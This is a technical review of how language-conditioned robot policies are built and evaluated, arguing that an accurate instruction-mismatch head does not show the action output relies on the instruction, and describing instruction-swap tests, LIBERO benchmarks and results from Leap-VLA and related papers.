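# Decodable Instructions and Behavioural Reliance in Embodied Policies

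## A network that acts and a head that checks the instruction

A language-conditioned robot policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red cup", and outputs motor commands. Some of these policies have a second output that indicates, for instance, whether the object named in the instruction is on the table or whether the recorded motion matches the instruction. An auxiliary head is any extra output trained alongside the action output, and a mismatch head is one that classifies whether an instruction fits the scene or the trajectory. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, built a mismatch head for a simulated robot arm and used its output to halt the arm when the instruction named an object that was not there.

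Such a head can be very accurate, but experiments published in 2026 give good reason not to assume that its accuracy shows anything about the part of the network that moves the arm.

### One representation, two outputs

Write o for the observation (the images and the robot's joint positions) and ℓ for the instruction. The bulk of the network turns them into internal activations,

h = f(o, ℓ),

and two smaller parts read the result. The action output computes motor commands from h. The mismatch head computes a single number g(h), an estimate of the probability that instruction and scene disagree. Because both parts can read h, it is the shared representation.

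In practice, h stands for the activations at every layer of the network, for every patch of the image and every piece of the instruction. In many current designs, each layer of the action part takes input from the corresponding layer of the main network. A head attached to the last layer may therefore share little input with an action output that draws mostly on the middle layers.

Joint training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

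L = L(action) + λ · L(head),

where λ sets how much the head's error counts. Both terms send corrections back into f, so both shape h. No term compares the two outputs with each other. After training, engineers often throw the head away. Yang and colleagues kept theirs as a gate, and a gate can stop the arm from outside whatever the action output does with the instruction.

A probe is a small classifier, similar to a head, that a researcher fits to frozen activations after training to find out what can be decoded from them. Unlike a probe, a head trained jointly with the policy can change h, so the information it decodes may be in h only because the head's loss trained the network to encode it.

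### How current policies are arranged

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. *π0* (2024) set out a design that many later systems follow. Image encoders turn the camera images into tokens, the vectors that make up the model's input sequence, and the words of the instruction supply more tokens. A transformer of about 3 billion parameters, the backbone, processes all the tokens together. Through attention, the activations of one token draw on those of others. A separate set of weights with about 300 million parameters, the action expert, attends to the backbone's activations and produces an action chunk of 50 successive motor commands. In *π*0.6* (2025), a later model of the same family, the action expert has 860 million parameters and the backbone has 4 billion.

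Some VLAs have no action expert. OpenVLA, one of two models that *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed, generates its actions one token at a time from a language model. The image patches come first in the sequence, followed by a text prompt that contains the instruction.

Action experts usually generate their chunks by flow matching. In training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk a, random noise ε of the same size and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

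aₜ = (1 − t)a + tε.

The network receives the mixture, t and h, and has to output the direction that leads from the action to the noise, ε − a. The loss is the squared error of that output v:

L(action) = E ‖v(aₜ, t, h) − (ε − a)‖².

At run time the expert starts from pure noise, at t = 1, and takes small steps, typically ten, against the predicted direction until a clean chunk remains. The context h stays fixed over these steps, and the instruction can affect the outcome only through it. *PAMAE* (2026), a paper on action experts, also uses h for the context encoded from observation, instruction and robot state.

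The formulas above follow *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose system belongs to a second family, world-action models (WAMs). A WAM learns to predict future video as well as actions, and is usually built on a pretrained video generator. Fast-WAM adds a 1-billion-parameter action expert to a 5-billion-parameter video model. The instruction is processed by a separate text encoder and is passed to the image and action tokens through cross-attention, which is attention to tokens outside their own sequence. Many WAMs generate a short clip of the expected future, then derive actions from it. Fast-WAM is trained to predict both video and actions, with the loss L(action) + λ · L(video), but at run time it drops the video branch and computes its actions from one pass over the current frame. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier model, GR-1, that also learned to predict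 images and actions jointly and needed only the actions at inference.

Both families learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, and each recording is labelled with an instruction. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the action loss, which measures only how closely the network's commands match the recorded ones.

### Two cups on a table

Suppose a table holds a red cup and a green cup. In every demonstration at this table, the operator picks up the red cup, and the demonstration is labelled "pick up the red cup". After training, a user asks for the green cup.

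For this table, the picture alone already fixes the demonstrated action. In symbols, the training data satisfy

p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o),

so a network that ignores the colour word can reach the same loss as one that reads it. The look of the table has become a scene proxy, a visual regularity that predicts the demonstrated task without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) calls the resulting behaviour a vision shortcut and traces it to data in which the scene very nearly determines the goal.

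The policy may still take the right cup. It may have learned to match colour words to objects from recordings at other tables, or inherited that ability from its pretrained backbone, and it may apply the ability here, though nothing in the demonstrations at this table requires it to. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a red and a green cup to describe the obvious fix, which is to record demonstrations of grasping each cup from an identical starting scene, each under its own instruction, so that the picture alone no longer predicts the action.

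Much of the experimental work on this problem uses *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark with 130 language-labelled manipulation tasks and 50 human-teleoperated demonstrations of each. Researchers mostly use four of its suites, which have ten tasks each. In Spatial, the target is one of two bowls that differ only in position. In Object, the target is a different item in each task. The Goal tasks have different outcomes but use the same objects in a fixed layout, and the Long tasks require longer sequences of actions.

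A policy can infer the task from the image more easily in some suites than in others. In Goal, all ten tasks start from the same arrangement of objects, so a policy that ignores the instruction cannot tell them apart. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this difference. It took training sets with faulty labels, removed demonstrations whose instruction did not seem to match the motion, and trained policies on the rest. The gains varied across suites, with success rising from 58.7% to 77.5% on Goal and from 70.3% to 76.7% on Spatial. The paper explains the variation by arguing that policies can rely on layout and object configuration in some suites, so cleaner labels matter less there. This is an interpretation of the results, though a plausible one.

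### Four claims about the green cup

Suppose the user types "pick up the green cup". Four different claims about what the network then does are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the instruction is decodable, meaning that a probe or head that reads h can recover the request for green better than a suitable baseline, such as a classifier that sees only the picture. This claim is about the activations, not about what the arm does.

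A network causally uses the instruction if changing its internal information about the instruction, at that information's natural strength, changes the action. An experimenter can test this with activation patching, by running the network once with "red" and once with "green", copying activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the commands change accordingly. The change must be at natural strength because a large enough change to the activations can move the arm even if the network doesn't normally use the information that was changed. Causal use doesn't establish which cup the robot will take, since the word "green" might slow the arm, or bend its path by a centimetre, while it still heads for the red cup.

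A policy relies on the instruction to the degree that the instruction determines its behaviour when other cues favour a different action. At this table, the familiar layout favours red but the instruction says green, so where the gripper goes shows which cue the policy follows. The direct test is to keep the scene fixed and change the instruction to request a different feasible task.

Task success is a separate measure from reliance on the instruction. A policy asked for the green cup may use the instruction to reach for it, then knock it over. A policy that ignores language and always reaches for the red cup can succeed every time the user asks for that cup. *APT* (2026) therefore scores language following separately from physical execution in its pick-and-place tests. On one suite, its policy followed the instruction in 82% of cases, compared with 62% for π0.5, the successor to π0. A plain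 success rate would have mixed this difference with differences in grasping skill.

If swapping one word in the instruction reliably sends the arm to the other cup, then the information was in the network and had an effect, even if a simple probe fails to find it. But decoding the instruction from the network's activations does not show that it affects behaviour. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes sensitivity to language, the accessibility of the target in the activations, and adherence to the instruction in behaviour. Shi and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier research on VLAs, arguing that studies of representations reveal what a model encodes but leave open whether it uses that information to produce actions.

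### From an accurate head to a competent policy

The inference at issue is that because the head detects mismatches, the policy understands and uses the instruction. At the table with two cups, a head that checks the scene should flag a request for a blue cup but pass a request for the green one, which is there. A head that checks trajectories should flag a recording in which the arm goes to the red cup under the label "pick up the green cup". To do either job properly, the network must combine the colour word with what the camera shows. On this reasoning, h contains that combination, and since the action output is computed from h, the action output uses it.

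The first step assumes that the head does not rely on a simpler cue, and whether it does depends on how the head was trained. Even if the first step holds, the last does not follow, because an output computed from h need not depend on everything in h, and the action loss rewards only actions that resemble the demonstrations.

Still, the belief has some basis, because training the head can influence the policy through shared weights. In the design of Yang and colleagues, the reasoning text that accompanies the verdict comes after the prompt, and each token in the backbone can attend only to earlier ones. For a given set of weights, the features that the action expert receives are therefore bit-for-bit identical with or without that text. Training on the text nevertheless changed the robot's behaviour, and weighting the auxiliary loss too heavily made the policy worse at ordinary tasks. This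 shows that the head's training affects the action output, but not that the action output has begun to use the head's information.

How far the action expert's loss shapes h is a design decision that the term "joint training" does not specify. In π*0.6, a stop-gradient prevents the expert's flow-matching loss from altering the backbone, which still learns about actions from a separate loss on actions written as discrete tokens. *VLAFlow* (2026) compared one of its own models with and without such a stop-gradient and got markedly better results without it.

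Auxiliary tasks in general also have a good record. *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* (2019) fed a navigation agent's internal features to extra reasoning modules, each with its own loss. Yuan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Fast-WAM averaged 91.8% success, while an otherwise identical model trained without the video loss averaged 83.8%, although neither generated video at run time. In *VLAFlow*, one model learns to describe its own action chunks in words. When the experimenters broke the pairing between chunks and descriptions but kept the same overall mix of descriptions, performance fell markedly on several tests outside the training distribution. The content of the auxiliary task therefore mattered there, beyond any general regularisation from an extra loss.

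These results concern how auxiliary training affects a policy, which is separate from how accurate the head is. *XS-VLA* (2026) trained a small model to name the image region containing the target. The policy built on that model succeeded more often, even though the model's accuracy at naming regions stayed limited. If a policy can benefit from a head that performs poorly, the head's accuracy is a doubtful measure of that benefit, and even an accurate head may not help the policy.

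Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, point out that systems like Fast-WAM rely on the assumption that the action pathway uses the information the auxiliary loss trains into the shared representation. Developers had validated these systems mainly by success rates, which can show that auxiliary supervision helps but not whether the action output uses that information. Testing this requires changing the instruction or the activations and observing how the arm responds.

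## How mismatch heads are trained and what their accuracy shows

To train a mismatch head, developers need pairs in which the instruction fits and pairs in which it does not. The labelled demonstrations supply the matched pairs, but mismatched pairs are harder to get. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), which describes a separate network that scores how well actions fit an instruction, points out that robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations. Synthetic wrong actions tend to look unrealistic, and having people label failures is expensive. It is cheaper to keep the existing recordings and swap the instructions between them.

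### Building the training pairs

The simplest method is shuffling. Within a batch of recordings, the training program keeps the images and motions and gives some recordings an instruction that belongs to another. Let y be 1 for a reassigned pair and 0 for an untouched one. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy of the head's estimate g(h),

L(head) = −[y log g(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(h))].

The loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. On balanced data, a head that has learned nothing minimizes its loss by always outputting 0.5, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per pair.

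Shuffling instructions causes some matching pairs to be labelled as mismatches. In a LIBERO suite of ten tasks, a randomly drawn instruction is correct about one time in ten. Which labels are wrong also depends on what the head is supposed to check. For example, all tasks in the Goal suite share one layout. If a recording shows the arm opening a drawer and its new instruction is to put the wine bottle on the rack, the instruction conflicts with the motion but fits the scene. Labelling this pair a mismatch is correct for a head that checks trajectories but wrong for one that checks scenes.

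A head that checks scenes therefore needs negatives whose instructions cannot be carried out. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for navigation agents, makes them by rewriting instructions to name a plausible object that is absent from the specified part of the house, then uses a vision-language model to verify the absence. Yang and colleagues took instructions from other tasks and checked them against the simulator's list of objects. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* uses no explicit negative labels. It trains its verifier contrastively, treating the other actions in the batch as implicit negatives for each instruction.

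The proportion of negatives also matters, because with seven negatives to every positive, a head that always reports a mismatch is right 87.5% of the time. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) trains a robot verifier at that ratio, on goals instead of instructions, but gives the positives and the negatives equal total weight in the loss, so always reporting a mismatch no longer has an advantage.

The head's loss is then multiplied by its weight λ and added to the total loss. Published weights for similar auxiliary losses range from 0.01 to 1. Ji and colleagues, for example, use 0.25 for a loss that contrasts the instructed target with other possible targets in the same view. These weights are not comparable because the losses have different scales, so developers have to find a workable value by trial and error.

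Designers must also choose where in the network the mismatch head reads. It can take a summary vector of the instruction, or the activations after image and instruction have mixed. In a language model, it can also sit at the end of the token sequence, where the model outputs its prediction as text. This choice limits what information the head can use and how much of that information is also available to the action output.

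### Cross-modal matching in navigation

*Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* gives the equations for an early example, a cross-modal matching task. At each step, its agent, AuxRN, moves to a neighbouring viewpoint in a photographed house or stops. A recurrent network turns the instruction into one feature vector per word, and the plain average of these vectors, f̄, summarises the instruction. Another recurrent network summarises the views so far. Attention then weights the word vectors by their relevance to this visual history, and the agent uses the weighted sum, f̂ₜ, to choose its next step.

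For the matching task, the training program replaces f̄ with the average from another instruction in the batch, with probability 0.5. It joins the result, f̄′, to f̂ₜ and passes both through a fully connected layer W and a sigmoid σ, which yields a number between 0 and 1. The paper gives the loss as

L(match) = −(1/T) Σₜ mₜ log σ(W[f̂ₜ, f̄′]),

where T is the number of steps and mₜ is the binary label that records whether the program shuffled the vector. As printed, the formula has only one of the two terms of the binary cross-entropy. On its own that term would reward a constant answer, so the working loss presumably included the other one. All auxiliary losses had weight 1 in the first stage of training and half that in the later stages, where the instructions were machine-generated and noisier.

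The shuffled sentence goes only to the matching module. The context f̂ₜ still comes from the correct instruction, so AuxRN is never trained to act on a wrong one. Because f̂ₜ is a weighted sum of the same word features whose plain average is f̄, a sufficiently flexible classifier could detect that the two vectors come from one sentence without using the photographs. The paper reports no accuracy for the matching head and no control to rule out this shortcut. It plots the head's output along two sample routes, where the value rises to almost 1 as the agent arrives. That suggests some dependence on what the agent has seen, but two routes are weak evidence.

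The ablation scored navigation mainly by success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for a detour. Adding the matching loss alone lowered SPL from 55.87% to 53.55% in houses from the training set, but raised it from 42.89% to 44.10% in 11 unfamiliar houses. The other three auxiliary tasks (retelling the route in words, estimating progress and predicting the next turn) each helped in both settings. All four together reached 58.89% in the training houses and 45.67% in the unfamiliar ones. The paper concludes that every task improves the agent on its own, but matching did so only in the unfamiliar houses. The table gives one figure per condition, without the spread over training runs, so a difference of one or two points may be noise.

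The extra loss may have improved the word features or the attention weights in some more general way, so the gain in unfamiliar houses does not show that the agent uses the match when it chooses a direction. The paper reports no test with a different instruction in the same house.

The paper makes two comparisons between a head's accuracy and the agent's performance, and their results differ. In unfamiliar houses, one version of the retelling module predicted 38.49% of words correctly, against 25.95% for the standard version, but its agent navigated slightly worse, with an SPL of 44.47% against 45.24%. For progress estimation, more accurate versions navigated better in unfamiliar houses. As the error fell from 0.80 to 0.32 to 0.16 across three versions, SPL rose from 42.21% to 43.16% to 44.74%. In familiar houses, however, the version with the middle error navigated worst.

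*Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the binary question with contrastive losses, which pull the representations of similar examples together and push those of dissimilar ones apart. For instructions, the similar examples are paraphrases, and the dissimilar ones include the same instruction with its parts shuffled or repeated. For trajectories, a route counts as similar if it is at most 1.2 times as long as the shortest one, and as dissimilar if it is at least 1.4 times as long. A memory bank adds 240 examples from earlier batches. The method discards dissimilar examples that lie too close to the original, assuming they are mislabelled, which is one way to handle the labelling problem that shuffling creates.

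Adding a trajectory loss with a weight of 0.1 and two language losses with weights of 0.01 each raised SPL in unfamiliar houses from 52.90% to 55.83%. These losses compare instructions with instructions and trajectories with trajectories, and no output classifies whether an instruction fits a route. A navigation agent can thus gain about three points from contrastive training without a mismatch head, which makes it harder to attribute the gain in AuxRN to mismatch detection itself.

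### A mismatch is a relation

Pairing two scenes, a table with a cup and a table with a bowl, with two instructions, "pick up the cup" and "pick up the bowl", gives four combinations, two of which match. Each scene and each instruction occurs in one match and one mismatch, so a detector that uses only the scene or only the instruction can do no better than chance.

Giving each input its own score and adding the two doesn't help either. Write s for the scene's score and r for the instruction's. Both mismatches would have to land above some threshold and both matches below it. But the total for the two matches,

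[s(cup table) + r(cup)] + [s(bowl table) + r(bowl)],

contains the same four terms as the total for the two mismatches, so the totals are equal and no threshold can separate them. Somewhere before the verdict, the network has to combine the word with the picture in a way that goes beyond addition. This argument needs all four combinations, and that condition will matter below.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, provide measurements that fit this reasoning. They worked with SmolVLA, a small VLA, trained on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite. After training, they froze the policy and attached detectors of unfamiliar input to different places inside it. Each detector compares the activations z for a new observation with the activations Z for the demonstrations:

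u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + ρI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

Here k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart, K holds the similarities among the demonstrations, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a small constant. The score u is close to 1 when a vector is far from all demonstrations and close to 0 when it coincides with one. Fitting the score requires no labels and does not change the policy's actions.

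Raw detectors read the tokens of one input before the transformer mixes them with the others, while fused detectors read the same tokens at the end of the backbone, after mixing. In the most relevant test, the researchers kept the scene but replaced its instruction with one from another training task whose objects were not in the scene. The policy had seen both the scene and the instruction in training, but never together. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an altered observation scores higher than an unaltered one, so 0.50 is chance. It also includes results for a strong paraphrase of the correct instruction, for comparison.

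| What the detector reads | Other task's instruction, objects absent | Strong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, raw | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two cameras, raw | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Robot state, raw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Instruction, fused | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Two cameras, fused | 0.54 and 0.56 | 0.53 and 0.55 |
| Robot state, fused | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Last hidden state of the action expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |

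Every raw detector stayed at chance on the mismatch. The raw camera and robot-state detectors could not detect it because their inputs had not changed, and the raw instruction detector failed because the sentence was not new to it. The fused detectors responded clearly on the instruction and state tokens but barely on the camera tokens. A mismatch head on this policy's camera tokens would therefore have had a much weaker signal than one on the state token, even though both are at the same depth of the same network.

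The last row also shows that the wrong instruction affects the action expert's activations, since the scene was identical in both conditions and only the words differed. When Keller and colleagues switched the instruction in the middle of a rollout, even the raw camera and state detectors rose above chance, to between 0.59 and 0.68. The paper attributes this to a change in the robot's behaviour, which led to unfamiliar views and positions. The words therefore had some influence on what the robot did, but these scores do not measure which task it was pursuing afterwards.

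The paraphrase column gives reason not to call these detectors mismatch heads. The fused instruction detector reached 0.99 for a feasible request in unusual words, but only 0.81 for a request that could not be fulfilled. The detectors measure distance from the demonstrations, and an incompatible pair is only one kind of input that is far from them. A request for the green cup might well trigger them too at the table where every demonstration takes the red one. The study covers one architecture, ten simulated tasks and three training runs.

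### How Leap-VLA learned to stop

Yang and colleagues trained a detector on actual mismatches. They started from a defect in their policy, which had seen only successful demonstrations in training and so had never learned to stay still. When the instruction named an object that was not there, the arm grasped something else or knocked things over. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters LIBERO's scenes and instructions, documents a similar failure. After its designers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed the gripper on air.

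To make negatives without new recordings, the Leap-VLA team paired existing recordings of scenes from the Goal suite with instructions from the other LIBERO suites. They kept a pair only if at least one object named in the instruction was missing from the simulator's object list. The target for each of these episodes was the zero action, a command to remain idle. The resulting 240 episodes, with 27 different mismatched instructions, made up 23% of the training samples over 15,000 steps of fine-tuning.

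A zero action is a difficult target for flow matching. With a = 0, the mixture in the training formula becomes aₜ = tε and the required output becomes ε, which equals aₜ/t. The expert must therefore output exactly its input divided by t for every noise sample, and any error leaves a small nonzero command. Small errors matter less in ordinary tasks, because many slightly different motions will pick up a bowl. The paper gives much the same explanation for why its negatives reduced but did not eliminate unwanted movement.

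The team then added written reasoning. For selected frames, an annotation pipeline produced a short text with the task, the current and next steps, a description of the scene and the positions of the relevant objects. The description always follows the image, so a missing object doesn't appear in it. The backbone learned to generate this text after the prompt, along with a verdict on whether the instruction and scene agree.

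Success can't be measured when the object in the instruction is missing from the scene, so the evaluation measured motion. Each mismatch condition used 30 scene-instruction pairs with three trials each, once with pairs from training and once with held-out pairs. In the table, the first number is the average change in brightness between successive video frames, on a scale from 0 to 255. The second is the share of frames in which that change exceeded 1. A completely frozen arm gives 0.02 and 0%.

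| Fine-tuning | Mismatch, training pairs | Mismatch, held-out pairs | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | manipulates the scene in nearly every rollout (qualitative) | same | not reported |
| Plus zero-action negatives | 1.29 / 41% | 1.31 / 41% | 20 of 20 |
| Plus feasible examples in Goal scenes | 2.24 / 66% | 2.28 / 70% | 20 of 20 |
| Plus reasoning text and verdict, gate off | 0.05 / 0% | 0.05 / 0% | 20 of 20 |
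| Same training, gate on | 0.02 / 0% | 0.02 / 0% | 20 of 20 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The team did not measure motion in the original policy, so the drop to 41% has no measured starting point. The paper also suggests in passing that the arm intervened in four episodes out of ten, but the 41% is a share of frames, and every episode could have contained some movement. Nor does the measure distinguish a grasp from an idle wobble. The contrast between the third and fourth rows is much firmer, because the team measured both in the same way and movement fell from about two thirds of frames to none.

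The cause of that contrast is less certain. The fourth condition added the scene descriptions, the object positions and the verdict together. The table has no row for training on descriptions without verdicts, or on verdicts without descriptions, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the verdict alone.

### The detector that recognised the scene

The verdict head that passed 20 of 20 feasible tasks replaced a first version that had learned to recognise the Goal scene and ignore the instruction. That was enough to reach a low loss, because every negative verdict in its training data belonged to a Goal scene and every positive verdict to some other scene. When the first version was used as a gate, it blocked every rollout, including all 20 feasible ones. Its written reasons cited objects that the instruction never mentioned.

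This head would have appeared highly accurate on test data with the same imbalance, because every Goal scene would have come with a mismatched instruction and every other scene with a matching one. Recognising the scene would have been enough to classify every example correctly. The team found the failure by running feasible tasks in Goal scenes. A detector can thus fail by using the scene as a proxy, just as a policy can. Jiang and colleagues, who work with frozen policies, separate information about the instructed target from information about the scene by fitting a probe for each.

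The action output did not learn the same shortcut. A policy trained on the zero-action negatives, without the reasoning text, completed all 20 feasible tasks, even though its negatives also came only from Goal scenes. One plausible reason is that the policy started from a checkpoint that could already perform LIBERO tasks, while the verdict had to be learned from scratch. The detector did worse than the action output here, so an inaccurate head does not prove that the policy ignores the instruction.

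To fix this, the team added the Goal suite's own feasible instructions to the reasoning data, on the same Goal scenes, so that the scene no longer predicted whether an instruction was feasible. The new head blocked 166 of 180 mismatched episodes (85 of 90 with training pairs and 81 of 90 with held-out pairs) and passed all 20 feasible ones. With only 20 feasible episodes, this result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, even if the trials were independent. False alarms are a known risk of such training. *VLN-NF* reports that simply adding a "not found" action to a navigation agent can make it give up too early.

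In every blocked case, the head's written reason correctly named the absent objects. All 14 misses belonged to one borderline family, in which a referenced object was partially present, and the verdict on these pairs changed from trial to trial. The paper counts no hallucinations among the 180 texts because every passing verdict affirmed that the objects were present. In the 14 misses, however, that affirmation was wrong, at least according to the object list.

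The first version also weighted the text loss too heavily. With the weight λ at 1.0, the policy completed only 6 of 20 feasible tasks, even without the gate. At weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, it completed 16, 19 and 20. The difference between 19 and 20 could easily be chance at this sample size, but the drop to 6 is far too large for that. On mismatched instructions, the policy moved in 0% of frames at all four weights, so testing only on mismatches would not have shown any difference between them.

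### A verdict the action expert cannot read

The policy froze on mismatched instructions even with the gate off. This might suggest that the policy was using the mismatch head's output to detect the mismatch.

The order of the tokens rules this out, because the features the action expert reads are computed before the first word of reasoning is generated. With the gate off, the system does not have to generate any reasoning. Training must have produced the freezing by changing the weights. The text loss changed the backbone's features for the image and instruction, and the action loss, with its zero-action examples, taught the expert to output zero actions in response to some of those features.

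The head's verdict and the policy's stillness have a common cause in training, and they might also depend on the same feature inside the network. The 14 misses give some reason to doubt this, because in those episodes the head did not flag the instruction but the policy still froze. If both outputs applied the same threshold to the same internal signal, they should have failed together. Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign of useful redundancy. It also means that the head's verdict does not perfectly predict what the policy will do, even in a system where both work well.

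The policy may be relying on a cruder cue than the presence of objects. As the paper describes them, the repaired data contain three of the four possible combinations: Goal scenes with Goal instructions, other scenes with their own instructions, and Goal scenes with instructions from other suites. The policy should stay still only in the third. Because the data never pair a Goal instruction with a scene from another suite, the network can identify mismatches by adding one point for a Goal scene and one for an instruction from another suite. Mismatches score two and feasible pairs score one, so the network doesn't have to check whether the named object is present.

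There is evidence that the verdict head does not use a crude rule based on suites. The reasons it gives name the right objects, and its errors occur where an object's presence is debatable, which would make no difference to such a rule. There is no similar evidence for the policy. It froze on the borderline pairs just as it did on the clear ones. The suite-based rule would explain this, but so would a lower threshold for treating an object as absent. Removing the wine bottle from a Goal scene and giving the familiar instruction to put it on the rack would help distinguish the two. The policy would move the arm if it followed the suite-based rule, and would stay still if it checked for the object. None of the reported conditions includes this test.

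Paired inputs also test the head more strictly. *XS-VLA* tested its model on 50 images, each with two different target instructions. The predicted region often changed with the instruction, but accuracy over the pairs was limited. Accuracy alone may not reflect this sensitivity to instructions, since a head can respond to a new instruction and still give the wrong answer.

Leap-VLA also covers only a narrow kind of mismatch, in which the instruction refers to an absent object. Absent objects are one of four families in *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions with false premises. In another family, all the objects are present but the instruction assumes a false spatial relation between them, and in a third, the requested action is physically impossible with the named objects. A head trained only on absent objects gets no training examples of either. Leap-VLA's mismatch results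 also all come from one model family on one simulated benchmark.

A detector of absent objects has nothing to detect when every named object is present, as with the green cup, so what the arm does depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues used *LIBERO-PRO* to test feasible changes of task in familiar scenes. Their policy succeeded in 20.4% of cases, compared with 0% to 6.8% for the other models listed. In some of the failures, the arm performed the trained task instead. When asked to put the wine bottle on the stove, it sometimes carried the bottle to the rack, and in both recorded failures of "turn off the stove" it turned the stove on. However, these figures come from a version of the model without the reasoning text or the verdict. The paper reports no test of whether the version that detects mismatches so well follows a different feasible instruction.

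## Testing reliance by changing the instruction in a fixed scene

The direct way to test whether a policy relies on its instruction is to change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. For example, if every demonstration at a table took the red cup, an experimenter puts everything in its usual starting position and asks for the green one. The result is the standard for judging reliance, regardless of what a head or probe can decode from the network.

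### Two scores and the two cups

Call the demonstrated task A and the newly requested task B. An instruction swap yields two rates:

N = P(robot completes B | scene of A, instruction for B)

O = P(robot completes A | scene of A, instruction for B).

Suppose two policies each lift the red cup in 95 of 100 trials when the user asks for it, and lift neither cup in the other five. The user then asks each policy for the green cup 100 times.

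| Outcome when asked for the green cup | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the green cup (N) | 5 | 5 |
| Lifts the red cup (O) | 90 | 4 |
| Lifts neither | 5 | 91 |
| Touches the green cup at some point | 6 | 85 |

Both policies succeed on the new task 5% of the time, and only the other rows show that they fail in different ways. Policy 1 repeats the demonstrated task, while Policy 2 mostly goes to the right cup but fails to lift it.

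A policy that ignores the instruction behaves the same way, on average, whatever the user asks for. Its success rates on the two requests can therefore add up to at most 100%, because the robot cannot lift only the red cup and only the green cup in the same trial. Policy 1's rates of 95% and 5% add up to 100%, so a policy that ignores the instruction could achieve them. If a scene has k mutually exclusive tasks, such a policy can average at most 1/k success across them. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) bases a benchmark on this limit.

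*MESA* (2026), another benchmark, combines the two rates into a single language following rate, L = S/(S + D), where S is success on the requested task and D is completion of some other feasible task. Policy 1 gets 5/95, or about 0.05, and Policy 2 gets 5/9, or about 0.56. The second figure is based on only nine trials. The ratio also shifts when one task is harder than the other. If a policy reaches for each cup half the time, but lifts the red one in 90% of attempts and the green one in 30%, it gets 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25 when asked for the green cup, rather than 0.5.

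### Why easier tests fall short

Success on the original task doesn't show whether a policy relied on the scene or the instruction, because both point to the red cup. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) examined this problem in navigation in *Shifting the Baseline*, training agents with one input replaced by zeros. In unfamiliar houses, an agent that followed written routes without vision succeeded in 22.1% of cases, compared with 19.6% for the full model. In another task, agents had to approach an object named in a question, and those that never received the question stopped slightly closer to the object than the full model did (4.11 against 4.17 metres). The first result depended on the training method, since the full model beat both single-input versions when the agents learned from their own moves instead of the correct ones. Thomason and colleagues recommended comparing every new system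 with versions that lack vision and versions that lack language.

A model trained without instructions shows how much of a benchmark can be solved from images alone. In *LangForce*, such a model came within about three points of its language-conditioned counterpart. This comparison doesn't show how the counterpart uses its instructions, which experimenters can test by blanking out the text after training.

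In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction while keeping the scene fixed on the four standard LIBERO suites. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous actions, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. A drop under an empty or random sentence shows only sensitivity, meaning that the text affects the behaviour in some way. π0's larger drop does not establish that it depends heavily on its instructions, because an empty prompt is also an unfamiliar input and may disrupt the policy for that reason alone.

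The swap results for π0 support this. In the Object suite, π0 completed the usual task in 26.8% of trials with no instruction. When Fang and colleagues asked for a different object in their corresponding test suite, π0 completed the usual task in 45.0% of trials and never completed the requested one. Receiving a normal sentence seems to have helped the policy act, even though it did not follow the instruction.

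Paraphrases instead test robustness to wording. If the user asks for "the crimson mug" instead of "the red cup", the policy should do the same thing as before, and a policy that ignores language does so perfectly. A high score is therefore evidence about reliance only if the policy has also passed a swap.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. Its 50 tasks cover objects that were previously in the background, alternative target objects, longer sequences and objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The team ran 50 trials per task and recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, which they call grounding, and whether the robot completed the task. They scored the original task in the same way. The table gives averages over the four suites, in percent.

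| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches original object | Completes requested task | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The contact rates can add up to more than 100% because the gripper may touch both objects in one trial. All three policies completed the original task several times as often as the requested one. For OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction barely affected which task the arm performed.

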